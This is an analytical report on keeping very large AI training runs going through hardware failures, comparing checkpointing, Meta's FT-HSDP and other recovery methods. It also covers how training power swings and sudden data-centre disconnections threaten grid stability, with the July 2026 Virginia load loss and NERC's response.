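Checkpoint-based recovery still works well on clusters of tens of thousands of GPUs. ByteDance achieved an effective training time of up to 97% in a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs, and Meta achieved 95 to 97% on about 32,000. Salpekar and colleagues found that a synchronous run on 98,000 GPUs needed about ten minutes to recover from each failure, even after much work to shorten restarts.

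| Step | Time at 98,000 GPUs |
|---|---|
| Finding replacement GPUs | Up to 5 minutes, much less with standbys |
| Reconnecting the network | About 200 seconds |
| Starting software, checking hardware and loading the checkpoint | Grows little with cluster size |
| First training step | About 200 seconds, compared with 20 for a normal step |

Finding replacements takes longest when the whole job gives up its GPUs and asks for new ones. Reconnecting the network took 17 seconds at 16,000 GPUs and about twelve times as long with six times as many GPUs. The first training step is slow because it involves compiling code and loading the first batches of data. These times are rough because Meta could not afford to repeat the experiment at this scale.

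At one failure every 18 minutes, Meta puts effective training time at 8 minutes in every 18, or 44%. Recovery takes the other 56%, compared with about 14% for saving and repeated work in the example above. Halving the recovery time would free 28 percentage points of the total time, while halving the time per save from 10 to 5 seconds would free about 4.

The 44% leaves out saving and repeated work, which makes it too high. But it also charges every failure a full ten minutes of recovery, which makes it too low if failures are random. A failure that strikes during a recovery wastes only the part already done. Daly's full formula allows for this:

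effective training time = (T − C) / [M × e^(R/M) × (e^(T/M) − 1)].

Saxena and colleagues instead measure the time to the next failure from the end of recovery. The table compares both methods with the sum of the three losses, C/T, T/(2M) and R/M, for 10-second saves at the intervals given by the Young-Daly rule.

| Method | Failure every 2.5 hours, 5-minute recovery | Failure every 50 minutes, 10-minute recovery | Failure every 18 minutes, 10-minute recovery |
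|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up the losses | 92% | 72% | 31% |
| Daly | 92% | 75% | 50% |
| Saxena and colleagues | 92% | 77% | 57% |

The methods agree when failures are rare, but differ by 26 percentage points when recovery takes more than half the time between failures. *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) notes that the simple formulas are valid only if saving, downtime and recovery are all short compared with the time between failures. A recovery time of 10 minutes is clearly not short when failures are 18 minutes apart. Even so, the best interval hardly changes in this example. Recovery time does not affect it in Daly's full model, which gives about 150 seconds instead of 147.

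The approximation becomes less accurate when saves take longer. Daly simulated failures every 15 minutes, with 5-minute saves and a 10-minute restart, and found that the simple model broke down completely. It predicts that a run takes about three times as long as the computation alone would, while the full formula gives five times.

Keeping machines on standby avoids much of the search for replacements. ByteDance installs the training software on them in advance, checks their hardware and keeps them in a low-power state until they are needed. If only the code has changed, ByteDance restarts the run on the same machines without rebuilding their software environment. On 16,384 GPUs, this restart took 65 seconds, compared with 768 seconds for resubmitting the whole job.

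When Kim and colleagues combined standbys with in-memory checkpoints on 64 GPUs, recovery still took 88 seconds. Setting up the replacement processes and loading the checkpoint took 35 seconds, and repeating lost steps took 53. They calculate that an 88-second recovery would take up 10.6% of the time on 131,072 GPUs, with a failure about every 14 minutes. A synchronous run of that size would probably lose much more time, since reconnecting the network alone took Meta 200 seconds at 98,000 GPUs.

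Meta saves a full checkpoint every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. If a synchronous run depended on these checkpoints and failed every 18 minutes on average, only 16% of its attempts to reach the next checkpoint would succeed. By Daly's formula, its effective training time would be about 20%. Meta can save this infrequently because its fault-tolerant system lets a failed replica copy the current state from replicas that are still running.

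## Training on while part of the cluster is down

A typical failure disables one server with eight GPUs, but in a synchronous run on 100,000 GPUs, the other 99,992 stop too. With Meta's FT-HSDP (fault-tolerant hybrid-sharded data parallelism), only the replica with the failed GPU goes offline, and the others keep training while it recovers.

### Replicas that can leave and return

Training within a replica works as before, so one failure still stops all of its GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues chose 10 to 20 replicas as a compromise. With smaller replicas, each failure would stop fewer GPUs, but each GPU would have to hold more of the model and of the update rule's running averages. For a two-trillion-parameter model, these would take up 3.4 GB per GPU in a replica of 8,192 GPUs and 27 GB in a replica of 1,024. Meta frees some GPU memory by moving the running averages to the servers' main memory.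 Fetching them back takes about 60 milliseconds per gigabyte, a small part of a 20-second step.

The arrangement also suits the network. Messages take 30 times as long to arrive between buildings as within a rack, so Meta keeps each replica inside one building, and only the all-reduce between replicas has to travel between buildings.

That all-reduce needed new software because in Nvidia's standard communication library, the GPUs run the exchange among a fixed list of participants. GPUs are badly suited to complicated decisions, such as whether an error is temporary or which connections to rebuild. Meta's version leaves these decisions to each server's CPU and uses the GPU only to move and add the numbers. The CPU can drop a participant that has stopped responding and admit a new one without restarting the others. In tests with up to 16 participants, the new all-reduce was about as fast as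 Nvidia's and used fewer of the GPU's computing units.

Before each training step, the replicas also have to agree on which of them are healthy. Meta tested this by emulating a 100,000-GPU job on ordinary processors before the real cluster was ready. Agreement initially took nine seconds, almost half as long as a training step. Engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds, and it later took the same time on the real cluster.

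### A failure and a recovery, step by step

Suppose four replicas, numbered 0 to 3, are finishing step 99 when a GPU in Replica 0 fails. It has already exchanged gradients with its counterpart in Replica 1, but not with those in Replicas 2 and 3. After 60 seconds without a response, the surviving replicas treat it as dead.

In each surviving replica, the lead GPU then checks whether all the others have completed the exchange. If they have, all the replica's GPUs apply the update. If any has not, they all discard their gradients and retry the step, which is safe because no weights have changed yet. Without this check, one part of a replica's model could be a step ahead of another.

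Replicas can reach different results, so Replica 1 may go on to step 100 while Replicas 2 and 3 are still at step 99. FT-HSDP allows this because a replica that has fallen behind can catch up the same way as one returning from repair.

In the paper's example of catching up, Replicas 0, 1 and 2 are about to start step 100, but Replica 3 is still at step 96. While the others compute step 100, Replica 3 copies their state from the end of step 99 instead of repeating the steps it missed. It then contributes a gradient of zero to the all-reduce, which leaves the sum of the other three gradients unchanged. All four replicas now have the same weights and apply the same update, so they start step 101 together.

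Each returning GPU fetches its share from a healthy server's main memory, over a different network from the one carrying training traffic. The healthy replicas don't have to pause for this copy as long as it takes less than a step. The returning replica resumes from its own saved position in the training data.

Meta stores a checkpoint every 33 minutes, although failures occur an estimated 18 minutes apart. The run needs these checkpoints only if all the replicas stop.

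### The test on 98,000 GPUs

Meta tested FT-HSDP once at full scale, training a dense model with several trillion parameters on 12 replicas of 8,192 H100s each, spread across four buildings. Each GPU ran at about 450 TFLOP/s, the same as without FT-HSDP. When engineers killed one replica, the other 11 continued at the same speed per GPU until it returned.

The failure stalled the whole run for about three minutes, twice as long as expected. Software that smooths out sudden changes in power use added 45 seconds, and a bug added another 45. The replica's return caused a second stall of about 100 seconds, partly because its first step was slow. The two measured stalls totalled about 4 minutes 40 seconds. Meta's headline figure of three minutes, compared with ten for a full restart, is right only if both 45-second delays are removed. Meta had fixed the bug and found a solution for the power software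 when it reported these results, but it had not repeated the test.

A three-minute stall every 18 minutes leaves 15/18, or 83%, of the time for training. Salpekar and colleagues report 80% because repairing the replica takes ten minutes in all. For the other seven minutes of the repair, only 11 of the 12 replicas are training:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%.

The paper prints 11/18 instead of 11/12, which must be a misprint because 11/18 would give 68%. The table applies the corrected formula to other stalls and to the 50-minute interval implied by the failure rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job.

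| Recovery method | Failure every 18 min | Failure every 50 min |
|---|---|---|
| Full restart, 10-minute stall | 44% | 80% |
| FT-HSDP, stalls as measured | 72% | 90% |
| FT-HSDP, 3-minute stall | 80% | 93% |
| FT-HSDP, 2-minute stall | 85% | 95% |

The last row assumes that a faster detector has replaced the 60-second timeout, a change Meta plans to make. FT-HSDP helps in every case, but the improvement from 44% to 80% depends on the higher failure rate. With failures every 50 minutes and the same three-minute stall, FT-HSDP gains only 13 percentage points.

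Google has used the same idea in production, which makes the general approach much more credible than one short test with one killed replica does. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a run that continued on fewer "slices" of Google's TPU chips whenever hardware failed, which happened several times an hour. Each interruption lasted tens of seconds, whereas waiting for replacement machines would have taken at least ten minutes. Throughput stayed at about 97% while a slice recovered, and the chips spent 93.4% of the run computing. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), the run was synchronous and used several pods of 8,960 chips in more than one data centre. Google has published few details of the design.

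Even with this approach, useful time falls as the cluster grows. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a Google team, models chips that each fail once a year. With 150,000 chips, continuing on the healthy ones raises useful time from 72% to 88%. With 2.4 million, the same method gives only 40%, because the run keeps stopping to reorganise. The team proposes letting groups of chips train separately and synchronise less often.

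### Effects on the model

Removing one of 12 replicas makes the batch a twelfth smaller and the gradient about 4% noisier. If failures occur at random every 18 minutes on average, there is a 43% chance of another during a ten-minute repair, so a run will often be missing two or more replicas.

Meta tested the effect of removing replicas during training on 256 H100s, using mixture-of-experts models with three billion active parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens of text. The removals began after 200 billion tokens. In the harshest setting, engineers removed three replicas at once for 4,000 steps, twice in every 11,000 steps. By the end, the models' prediction errors and their results on coding, reasoning, mathematics and general text were indistinguishable from those of an uninterrupted run with the same amount of data. Progress fluctuated more in the short term, especially with three replicas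 missing.

Meta could reduce these fluctuations by lowering the learning rate when replicas were missing:

adjusted rate = normal rate × √(healthy replicas / all replicas).

With 11 of 12 replicas running, scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size lowers it by 4%. Lowering it in direct proportion to the batch size, by 8%, generally worked less well.

It is uncertain how far these results extend to a frontier run. The large model was dense and used a thousand times as many parameters per token as the small ones, but Meta trained it too briefly to judge its final quality. The pattern of failures also differs. At one failure every 18 minutes, a run of 11,000 steps of 20 seconds each would have about 200 failures, each removing a replica for around 30 steps. In the harshest small-scale test, replicas were absent for long periods but left and returned only a few times. Salpekar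 and colleagues reply that almost nobody can afford repeated experiments at full scale, and that developers routinely use small models to tune large runs. That is a reasonable defence of the method, though a large model may have instabilities that small ones lack.

PyTorch's *Fault Tolerant Llama* tested a public implementation of the same idea under frequent failures. It trained a one-billion-parameter model on 300 GPUs in 30 replicas and killed a replica every minute, 1,100 times in total. The run saved no checkpoints, yet 82% of its steps succeeded. In a second test, with a failure every 15 seconds on average, the number of working replicas sometimes fell to one. The batch was then a thirtieth of its normal size, which made the gradient over five times as noisy and caused the prediction error to spike. A real run can avoid this by pausing when too few replicas remain.

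### Keeping the batch constant

Dropping a whole replica idles thousands of healthy GPUs along with the faulty one. *ElasWave* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) instead redistributes the missing work. Suppose three replicas each process two sequences at a time, and a GPU in one of them fails. Its counterparts in the other two take three sequences each, so the total remains six. These GPUs now have more work than the rest of their pipelines, so the software moves some of their layers to other GPUs and raises the clock speed of any that still lag.

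On 96 Huawei chips, this gave 1.6 times the throughput of PyTorch's method. The advantage would be far smaller in Meta's cluster. With 11 of 12 replicas still running, even recovering all the lost capacity would raise throughput by only 9%. Higher clock speeds also require spare power, and a site already using its full power budget may have none.

Replacing failed machines quickly can also keep the batch constant. For its largest model in 2023, Google kept a few blocks of chips in each pod on standby, according to *Gemini* (2023). It also restored lost state from an intact replica's memory instead of from storage. The share of time spent on useful training rose from 85% for earlier models to 97%.

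*PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) swaps in a spare machine without ending the job. During every step, each machine sends its share of the optimiser's running averages to a machine in another replica. The weights need no backup because other replicas already hold them. On up to 512 A100s, a swap took less than 40 seconds, and the backups did not measurably slow training. But all machines must pause while the software rebuilds their connections, which would probably take much longer in a cluster the size of Meta's.

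FT-HSDP also needs spares, because a replica can't return until it has a full set of working GPUs. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) assumes that hardware repairs take three to five days. At the failure rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 100,000 GPUs would have about 22 hardware failures a day. If each failure put an eight-GPU server out of use for that long, 70 to 110 servers would be missing at any time, less than 1% of the cluster. If each put a 72-GPU rack out of use instead, 5 to 8% of the racks would be missing. Reflection avoids this by keeping two trays in every rack in reserve, but those trays hold 11% of the GPUs.

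### Redundant work and recovery in place

Lee and colleagues' SPARe method assigns each share of the data to several replicas in advance. With three replicas and three shares, for example, replica A has shares 1 and 2, B has 2 and 3, and C has 3 and 1. Normally each replica computes only the first share on its list. If A fails, C computes share 1 as well as share 3, and the step still uses the full batch. After further failures, the software reorders the lists to keep the number of rounds of computation as low as possible.

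The extra work SPARe requires is almost entirely computation, since every replica already holds the whole model. Even with hundreds of replicas, losing one means that another has to compute two shares while the rest wait, so a step takes about twice as long after the first failure. SPARe still needs far less computation than ordinary replication, which computes every copy of every share all the time.

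Lee and colleagues simulated a cluster of 600,000 H100s with a failure every five minutes and a 60-minute restart. Compared with a run without failures, training took 2.3 to 2.9 times as long with SPARe and 3.9 to 6.1 times as long with ordinary replication. With checkpoints alone, training hardly progressed.

The SPARe simulation did not include FT-HSDP. At the simulated failure rate, a three-minute stall after each failure would leave FT-HSDP 40% of the time for training. With ten-minute repairs, about two of its 12 replicas would be missing on average, so the run would take about three times as long as one without failures. That is slightly worse than SPARe's result, but the SPARe simulation allows only 0.1 seconds for removing a failed replica from the exchange. If FT-HSDP's stall were 30 seconds, its run would take only about 1.3 times as long as one without failures. Detecting failures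 faster therefore looks more worthwhile than doubling the computation.

Leto handles failures that crash the training software but leave the hardware usable. The contents of a GPU's memory normally disappear when the process that owns them crashes, so Kim and colleagues keep the weights and running averages in memory that belongs to a separate process. A second copy of the training program waits on each GPU with its connections already open. After a crash, these copies take over and repeat at most the interrupted step. If the crash interrupted an update, Leto restores the part that was changing and finishes the rest. It can also reconstruct small damaged areas of GPU memory from redundant data in the server's main memory.

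Recovery took 6 to 19 seconds in tests on up to 72 GPUs. The waiting program used 2.2 GiB of GPU memory in one test, but Leto can shut it down if training needs the space. In a simulation of up to 131,072 GPUs with failures every ten minutes, Leto raised effective training time by about four percentage points over in-memory checkpoints with standbys. The simulation assumed that half the failures left the hardware usable. That share was 23% at ByteDance and 73% in a smaller study, so the true figure is uncertain. If a failure occurred every 18 minutes, a failure that Leto could not handle would still occur every 23 minutes at the lower share, or every 67 minutes at the higher one. A large run using Leto would therefore also need something like FT-HSDP.

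| Method | Batch after a failure | Main cost | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-HSDP | Smaller | Idle GPUs in the failed replica | 98,304 GPUs, measured |
| ElasWave | Unchanged | More work for the remaining GPUs | 96 chips, measured |
| PHOENIX | Unchanged | Spare machines, backups in main memory | 512 GPUs, measured |
| SPARe | Unchanged | Two to three times the computation | 600,000 GPUs, simulated |
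| Leto | Unchanged | 0.6% longer steps, some GPU memory | 72 GPUs measured, 131,072 simulated |

### Reproducibility

When a run continues with missing replicas, the data in each step depends on when hardware fails, so engineers who repeat the run to investigate a fault may get a different model. This is a serious drawback because comparing repeated calculations is one of the main ways to find silent data corruption. Google requires strict repeatability on its TPU supercomputers for this reason.

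Leto avoids the problem for the failures it covers. When the training software was deterministic, a run that crashed every ten steps had exactly the same prediction errors as an uninterrupted one. ElasWave preserves the batch size and reassigns the streams of random numbers that training uses, which reduced the deviation from an uninterrupted run by 78%. FT-HSDP guarantees only that the run uses each batch once. In principle, logging which replicas took part in each step could make such a run repeatable if the arithmetic was also deterministic.

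### Faults that affect every replica

FT-HSDP relies on at least one replica surviving with a correct copy of the model. Spreading replicas over several buildings makes a local power failure unlikely to destroy every copy. PHOENIX keeps fewer copies of the running averages, so their placement matters more. Xie and colleagues consider a case in which each rack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any step. One backup in a different rack leaves a risk of about 13% that some state is lost during 100,000 steps. A second backup, in a third rack, reduces the risk to about 1 in 80,000.

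A run has to go back to a stored checkpoint from before the error if a software bug crashes every replica or all-reduce has already spread a wrong gradient. Extra copies do not help in either case, and a replica that returns after a wrong gradient has spread would copy the corrupted weights.

Xie and colleagues calculate that a full restart loses an average of 16.7 minutes of work when checkpoints are 33 minutes apart. Recovery takes another ten minutes. Software bugs and numerical errors caused about one in eight interruptions of Meta's 32,000-GPU job. If all such faults forced a full restart, a run with a failure every 18 minutes would restart every 2.4 hours and lose about 19% of its time. The actual loss is probably much smaller, since many bugs crash only one replica, but it is still a good reason to save checkpoints more often than every 100 steps. In Google's production run, the system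 rarely failed to continue on fewer chips, but those failures took up about 3% of the total time, as much as all the successful reconfigurations combined.

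## Power swings, sudden load loss and the stability of the grid

When a failure stops a synchronous run, all the chips in the cluster drop from near their maximum power to near idle within milliseconds, then climb back when training resumes. Power also drops briefly in each training step of a healthy run, so a large run can disturb the grid that supplies it. The disturbance can also start on the grid, where a short circuit on one power line can make many data centres switch to backup power together. The grid then loses gigawatts of demand within about a minute.

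A grid stores very little energy, so generators have to match demand from moment to moment. In North America, their turbines turn in step with an alternating current of 60 cycles per second, or 60 hertz (Hz). If demand suddenly falls, the surplus power speeds up the turbines and raises the frequency, while a jump in demand lowers it. Sudden changes in demand also change the voltage, and a frequency or voltage outside a narrow range can damage equipment.

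### How training makes power swing

During each training step, GPUs compute at close to full power, then use much less while they exchange gradients. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), by a team from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports measurements of this pattern from a large training job on H100 racks. The dips can come about a second apart or tens of seconds apart, depending on the job.

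Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *EasyRider*, put the drop for an H100 at 80%. On that figure, 50,000 GPUs that draw 35 MW while computing fall to 7 MW while communicating. At a gigawatt site, GPUs take about 400 MW of the total on Epoch AI's breakdown. If all of them trained one model and dropped by 80%, the swing would be

0.8 × 400 MW = 320 MW.

A fast gas turbine can change its output by 10 to 20 MW a minute, so a single turbine would need 16 to 32 minutes to match a 320 MW change in load that takes milliseconds. A large grid shares the change among many generators. If the grid carries 100,000 MW, a 320 MW drop is only 0.3% of demand.

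No publicly known run is large enough to cause a 320 MW swing. GPT-6 Astra trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, and 100,000 GPUs drawing up to 1.2 kW each would swing by about 96 MW. Separate jobs also disturb the grid less than one large job, because their dips rarely coincide. If five equal jobs shared the 400 MW, each would swing by 64 MW, but their combined swing would typically be about 64 × √5 = 143 MW.

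Failures cause longer drops in power draw than ordinary training steps do. At one failure every 18 minutes, the power draw of a run that restarts from checkpoints would drop 80 times a day, for around ten minutes each time. Fault-tolerant training shortens these drops, but protecting the grid can slow recovery. Meta's power-smoothing software added 45 seconds to the stall in its test on 98,000 GPUs.

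### Resonance

Repeated swings can do more harm than a single drop because grids have natural frequencies at which they oscillate. Generators in one region speed up slightly while those in another slow down, and power surges back and forth along the lines between them. A load that varies at one of these frequencies makes the oscillation a little larger with each cycle.

A simple oscillator pushed repeatedly at its natural frequency eventually swings 1/(2ζ) times as far as it would move under a steady push of the same size, where the damping ratio, ζ, measures how quickly the oscillation dies away by itself. With a damping ratio of 5%, it swings ten times as far. At 0.25 Hz, the oscillation would take about 13 seconds to reach most of that size.

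Choukse and colleagues describe three ranges of natural frequencies.

| Frequency | What oscillates |
|---|---|
| Well below 1 Hz | Distant parts of the grid, connected by long lines |
| About 1 to 2.5 Hz | Generators in the same plant or in neighbouring plants |
| 7 Hz to over 100 Hz | Sections of a turbine's shaft, twisting against each other |

The measured power swings were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 Hz, which overlaps with the two lower ranges, where oscillations occur between generators or regions. Twisting is the most alarming possibility, since it can fatigue or break a turbine shaft. But the evidence for this danger is weaker than for the other oscillations, because the measured swings lie mostly below 7 Hz.

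Long training steps do not keep a run clear of these frequencies. Jensen and colleagues analysed a power trace based on the same measurements and found its largest dips about 22 seconds apart, or 0.045 Hz. However, a dip that repeats regularly also contains variations at every multiple of its basic frequency. For a rectangular dip, the size of the variation at the nth multiple is

(2 × depth / nπ) × |sin(nπ × dip length / step time)|.

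Suppose power drops by 320 MW for 2 seconds of every 20-second step. The basic frequency is 0.05 Hz, and its fifth multiple is 0.25 Hz. At that frequency, power varies by

(2 × 320 / 5π) × sin(π/2) ≈ 41 MW

above and below its average. Real steps vary in length, which spreads this variation over a range of frequencies and weakens its effect.

In January 2019, a similar disturbance, an oscillation at 0.25 Hz, spread far across the grid. According to Choukse and colleagues, an unstable gas-fired unit in Florida caused it with power swings of about 200 MW, and it stopped only when operators took the unit out of service. Jensen and colleagues blame an oscillating load instead, and report damage to generators hundreds of miles away. The generator is the more convincing cause, because removing it ended the oscillation. The damage is less certain, since Choukse and colleagues mention no serious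 disruption. The power swings from the training run in the example would be a fifth to two fifths as large as the Florida unit's, depending on whether the 200 MW measures the swing to one side of the average or the full range.

The H100 power trace and the 2019 oscillation were measured, but the claim that one training run could set off a similar oscillation comes from a calculation. Its result depends heavily on damping, which changes with the lines and power plants in use. A 2019 study by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, found that most of the dominant oscillations were well damped. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reported significant oscillations involving large loads that develop within seconds, too quickly for operators to respond, but did not give their size.

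Utilities can protect themselves by limiting how a data centre's power varies. A typical agreement sets a maximum ramp rate in each direction, in megawatts per second, and a smaller range within which power can move freely. It may also limit variation at particular frequencies. In one example from Choukse and colleagues, fluctuations between 0.1 and 20 Hz may contain at most 20% of the total fluctuation energy. These limits differ between utilities and can prevent a site from being built. Jensen and colleagues say that some recent projects failed to win approval because of the instability that training can cause.

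### Ways to smooth the swings

One remedy is to give the GPUs filler work whenever their power drops. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that checks each GPU's activity every millisecond and starts unneeded matrix multiplications during dips. It can hold a GPU at up to 100% of its rated power and slows training by less than 5%. However, it wastes energy and occupies processor cores that the training job may need. A crash in the filler program can also bring down the training job on the same GPU. Cloud companies usually can't run their own software, including a program like Firefly, on GPUs that a customer has rented.

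Nvidia's GB200 can do something similar in hardware. The operator sets a minimum power, limits on how fast power can rise and fall, and a delay before power starts to fall after the work stops. Choukse and colleagues tested a floor of 65% of rated power on real GB200s with an artificial workload. When they then simulated a 90% floor on the power trace from the H100 job, energy use rose by 10.5%. The same increase would add about 33 GWh to a run like Grok 4, which used an estimated 310 GWh.

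The GB200's power-smoothing feature sets a floor on the chip's power of at most 90% of its rating. Because the chip can also briefly exceed its rating by 10%, its power can still vary by 20% of the rating. With 400 MW of GPUs, the highest floor would reduce the largest swing from 320 MW to 80 MW. It wouldn't be enough for a utility that allowed a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW. The feature also wears out with use, and each GPU records how much of the feature's life remains.

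Energy storage avoids most of this waste. It charges during dips and discharges when the GPUs need full power, which can also reduce the site's peak demand. Nvidia's GB300 racks have capacitors for this purpose, but they smooth only swings lasting up to about 60 milliseconds. Longer swings require batteries or extra GPU work.

A battery needs to hold surprisingly little energy to cover the dip in a training step. The 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack draw up to 86 kilowatts, so an 80% drop is 69 kilowatts. Over two seconds, the battery has to absorb

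69 kW × 2 s = 138 kJ, or 38 watt-hours,

which is less than many laptop batteries hold. The difficulty is absorbing it at 69 kilowatts. A battery that can do so usually stores far more energy than the job requires.

EasyRider, the system that Jensen and colleagues built, combines a rack battery with a filter of capacitors and inductors. If the rack's power falls by D, the battery at first absorbs the whole difference and then gradually less. After t seconds, it is absorbing

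D × e^(−βt),

where β is the ramp limit, set here at 10% per second. The power drawn from the grid therefore takes about 30 seconds to settle at its new level. If every rack at the gigawatt site had such a battery, a 320 MW drop would reach the grid at 32 MW per second at first. The batteries would absorb 320 MW × 10 s, or 0.9 MWh, in total.

The same equation shows how much of a repeated swing gets through. At frequency f, the share that reaches the grid is

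1 / √(1 + (2πf/β)²).

About 6% of the variation gets through at 0.25 Hz, so the 41 MW variation in the earlier example would fall to under 3 MW. At 0.045 Hz, the frequency of the largest dips in the H100 trace, a third gets through. The capacitors and inductors add to the smoothing above about 4 Hz.

Jensen and colleagues tested a 10-kilowatt prototype, about a tenth the size of a GB200 rack, with the published H100 trace and with measurements from a small model on two old GPUs. The prototype kept power changes below 10% per second and met the team's limit on variation above 2 Hz. The team chose both limits based on earlier research, so a particular utility might set stricter ones. In principle, a whole site stays within the limits if every rack does.

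In the two-GPU test, EasyRider used 19% less energy than filler work. Much of the saving came from avoiding a warm-up of about 41 seconds, which would hardly matter in a run lasting months. The prototype's parts cost about $3,500, or $0.35 per watt. At that price, equipping a gigawatt of racks would cost $350 million, less than 1.25% of the estimated price of GB200 racks. A battery-ageing model predicts that the battery would last about 60 years with the power pattern of one H100 job and about a decade with deeper, more frequent swings.

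Rack batteries are much less suited to slow ramps. Suppose a job ends and the site has to reduce its power by 320 MW at 20 MW a minute, the pace of one fast turbine. This takes 16 minutes, and storage would have to absorb

½ × 320 MW × 16/60 h ≈ 43 MWh,

almost 50 times as much as in the EasyRider example. Choukse and colleagues consider such events too rare to justify that much storage in the racks, and would have the GPUs ramp down with filler work instead. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the wasted electricity would cost about $4,300. That is cheap at the end of a job but expensive for a run that fails every 18 minutes.

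| Remedy | Changes it can smooth | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler computation | Dips and slow ramps | Wasted energy, up to 5% slower training | Tests on GPUs |
| Power floor and ramp limits in the chip | Dips and slow ramps, except the last 20% of rated power | 10.5% more energy with a 90% floor | Hardware test at 65%, simulation at 90% |
| Capacitors in the rack | Up to about 60 milliseconds | Tied to one product | Built into GB300 racks |
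| Rack battery with filter | Swings faster than about 0.02 Hz | $0.35 per watt | 10-kilowatt prototype |
| Site battery | Slow changes in the whole site's power | Large purchase before the site fills up | Not tested in either study |

A site battery also leaves the equipment between the racks and the grid connection exposed to the swings. Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend combining rack batteries for the dips with chip controls for the ramps, and adding site batteries at the largest sites. They also propose a last-resort monitor that detects dangerous frequencies and responds by first slowing the GPUs, then disconnecting some of them. Disconnecting too much at once would itself cause a disturbance.

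### When many data centres leave the grid together

Data centres monitor their supply voltage and switch to batteries and generators if it moves too far from normal. This is sensible for each site, but a fault on a major line lowers the voltage over a wide area, so many sites can switch at the same time. Ride-through is the ability of a load to stay connected during a brief disturbance like this.

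The largest load loss so far on the grid of PJM Interconnection, which serves much of the eastern United States, happened in northern Virginia on 22 July 2026. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives PJM's account and preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility. At 7:56 a.m., a wire on a 230,000-volt line pulled out of its fitting, probably because badly tightened bolts had made the fitting overheat. The resulting short circuit carried 28,800 amps. Protective equipment disconnected the line within two or three cycles, at most a twentieth of a second.

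The equipment then tried to reconnect the line several times, as designed, in case the fault had cleared, but it had not. Data centres began to disconnect from the grid, and 24 seconds after the line had first opened, Dominion recorded a first loss of 2,970 MW. The drop in demand raised the voltage. A little over a minute later, another 1,099 MW of load disconnected.

PJM attributes the second loss to high voltage, but another dip may have contributed, because the loss came ten seconds after the last failed attempt to reconnect the line. The delay before the first loss suggests that repeated dips contributed more to it than the initial fault did, unless the recording system was slow.

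The two losses add up to 4,069 MW, but PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW. Demand across its grid fell by 3,779 MW, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, while Dominion's records show a fall of 3,869 MW in its own area. Henry's *Large Load Risk* gives roughly 3,000 MW for the same event, but that is close to the first loss alone, so PJM's figure is the better estimate of the whole event.

The grid's frequency reached 60.092 Hz. Automatic switches and operators lowered the voltage by disconnecting capacitor banks, which raise it, and connecting reactors, which reduce it. PJM also cut generation and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes; the rules allow 30. McLaughlin (2026), in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*, reported that sensors detected voltage disturbances as far away as Chicago. PJM found no significant effect on reliability.

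Data centres returned to the grid within 30 minutes, which can also strain it. Restoring 3,800 MW over half an hour adds about 127 MW of load a minute on average, equal to the combined ramp rate of 6 to 13 fast gas turbines. A quicker return would need more ramping capacity.

Earlier losses in the same area were smaller. On 10 July 2024, a fault on another 230,000-volt line led to six successive faults and the loss of about 1,500 MW of load, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026). Grid frequency rose to 60.047 Hz. PJM lost a similar amount of load on 17 February 2025. NERC's investigation of the 2024 event found that the data centres' own protection systems, not the utility's equipment, had disconnected all of the load, according to POWER Magazine's *Ride-Through*.

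Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said after the 2026 event that data centres are too sensitive to voltage and disconnect too early. Grid operators had a similar problem with wind and solar farms, whose electronics used to switch off during minor disturbances. PJM and its members approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for these farms in 2019.

The Virginia figures cover data centres of all kinds, so they do not show how much of the lost load was AI training. Cryptocurrency mines also lose load suddenly. NERC reviewed 26 events in Texas between January 2023 and September 2025 and found that a mine can lose 17% to 95% of its demand within milliseconds of an ordinary fault.

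A loss on the scale of the Virginia event would be much more dangerous in Texas, which has its own, smaller grid. Jensen and colleagues report that ERCOT, the grid's operator, found that losing 2.0 to 2.6 GW of data centre load at once could destabilise the whole system and cause cascading blackouts. PJM lost about one and a half to two times that much in the Virginia event. Losing two or three one-gigawatt sites at once could reach the Texas limit. The Abilene campus could use about 1,150 MW at full load, more than half of the 2.0 GW figure, based on Epoch AI's estimate of its IT power and a peak PUE of 1.4.

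Staying connected would only partly solve the problem for a site devoted to one training run. If a voltage dip crashes a few servers, the other chips have to wait for them, and the site's power draw still falls by hundreds of megawatts. Ride-through therefore has to extend to the racks, and the site also needs a way to keep its power draw up while the run recovers.

### NERC's alert to grid companies

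NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), issued on 4 May, is a Level 3 alert about what NERC calls computational loads, which include AI data centres, ordinary data centres and cryptocurrency mines. An earlier, less urgent alert had asked grid companies how they were managing these loads. NERC concluded from the replies that the companies generally lacked adequate procedures. The new alert sets out seven actions.

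| | Responsible | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transmission planners and planning coordinators | Collect the data needed to model each site, including its size, ramp rates, protection settings, backup power and use |
| 2 | Transmission planners and planning coordinators | Study how much computational load each area can take, and which faults could remove a dangerous amount at once |
| 3 | Planning coordinators | Review a site again if it grows, changes its electrical settings or switches to a very different use |
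| 4 | Transmission owners | Test sites before they enter service, if possible at full load, at no load and with voltage 10% above and below normal |
| 5 | Planners and transmission owners | Prevent ordinary faults from cutting off computational loads, and work with customers on ride-through |
| 6 | Transmission owners | Install fault recorders or gain access to existing ones, and share the data |
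| 7 | Grid operators | Set up direct communication with sites and give them instructions that prevent emergencies |

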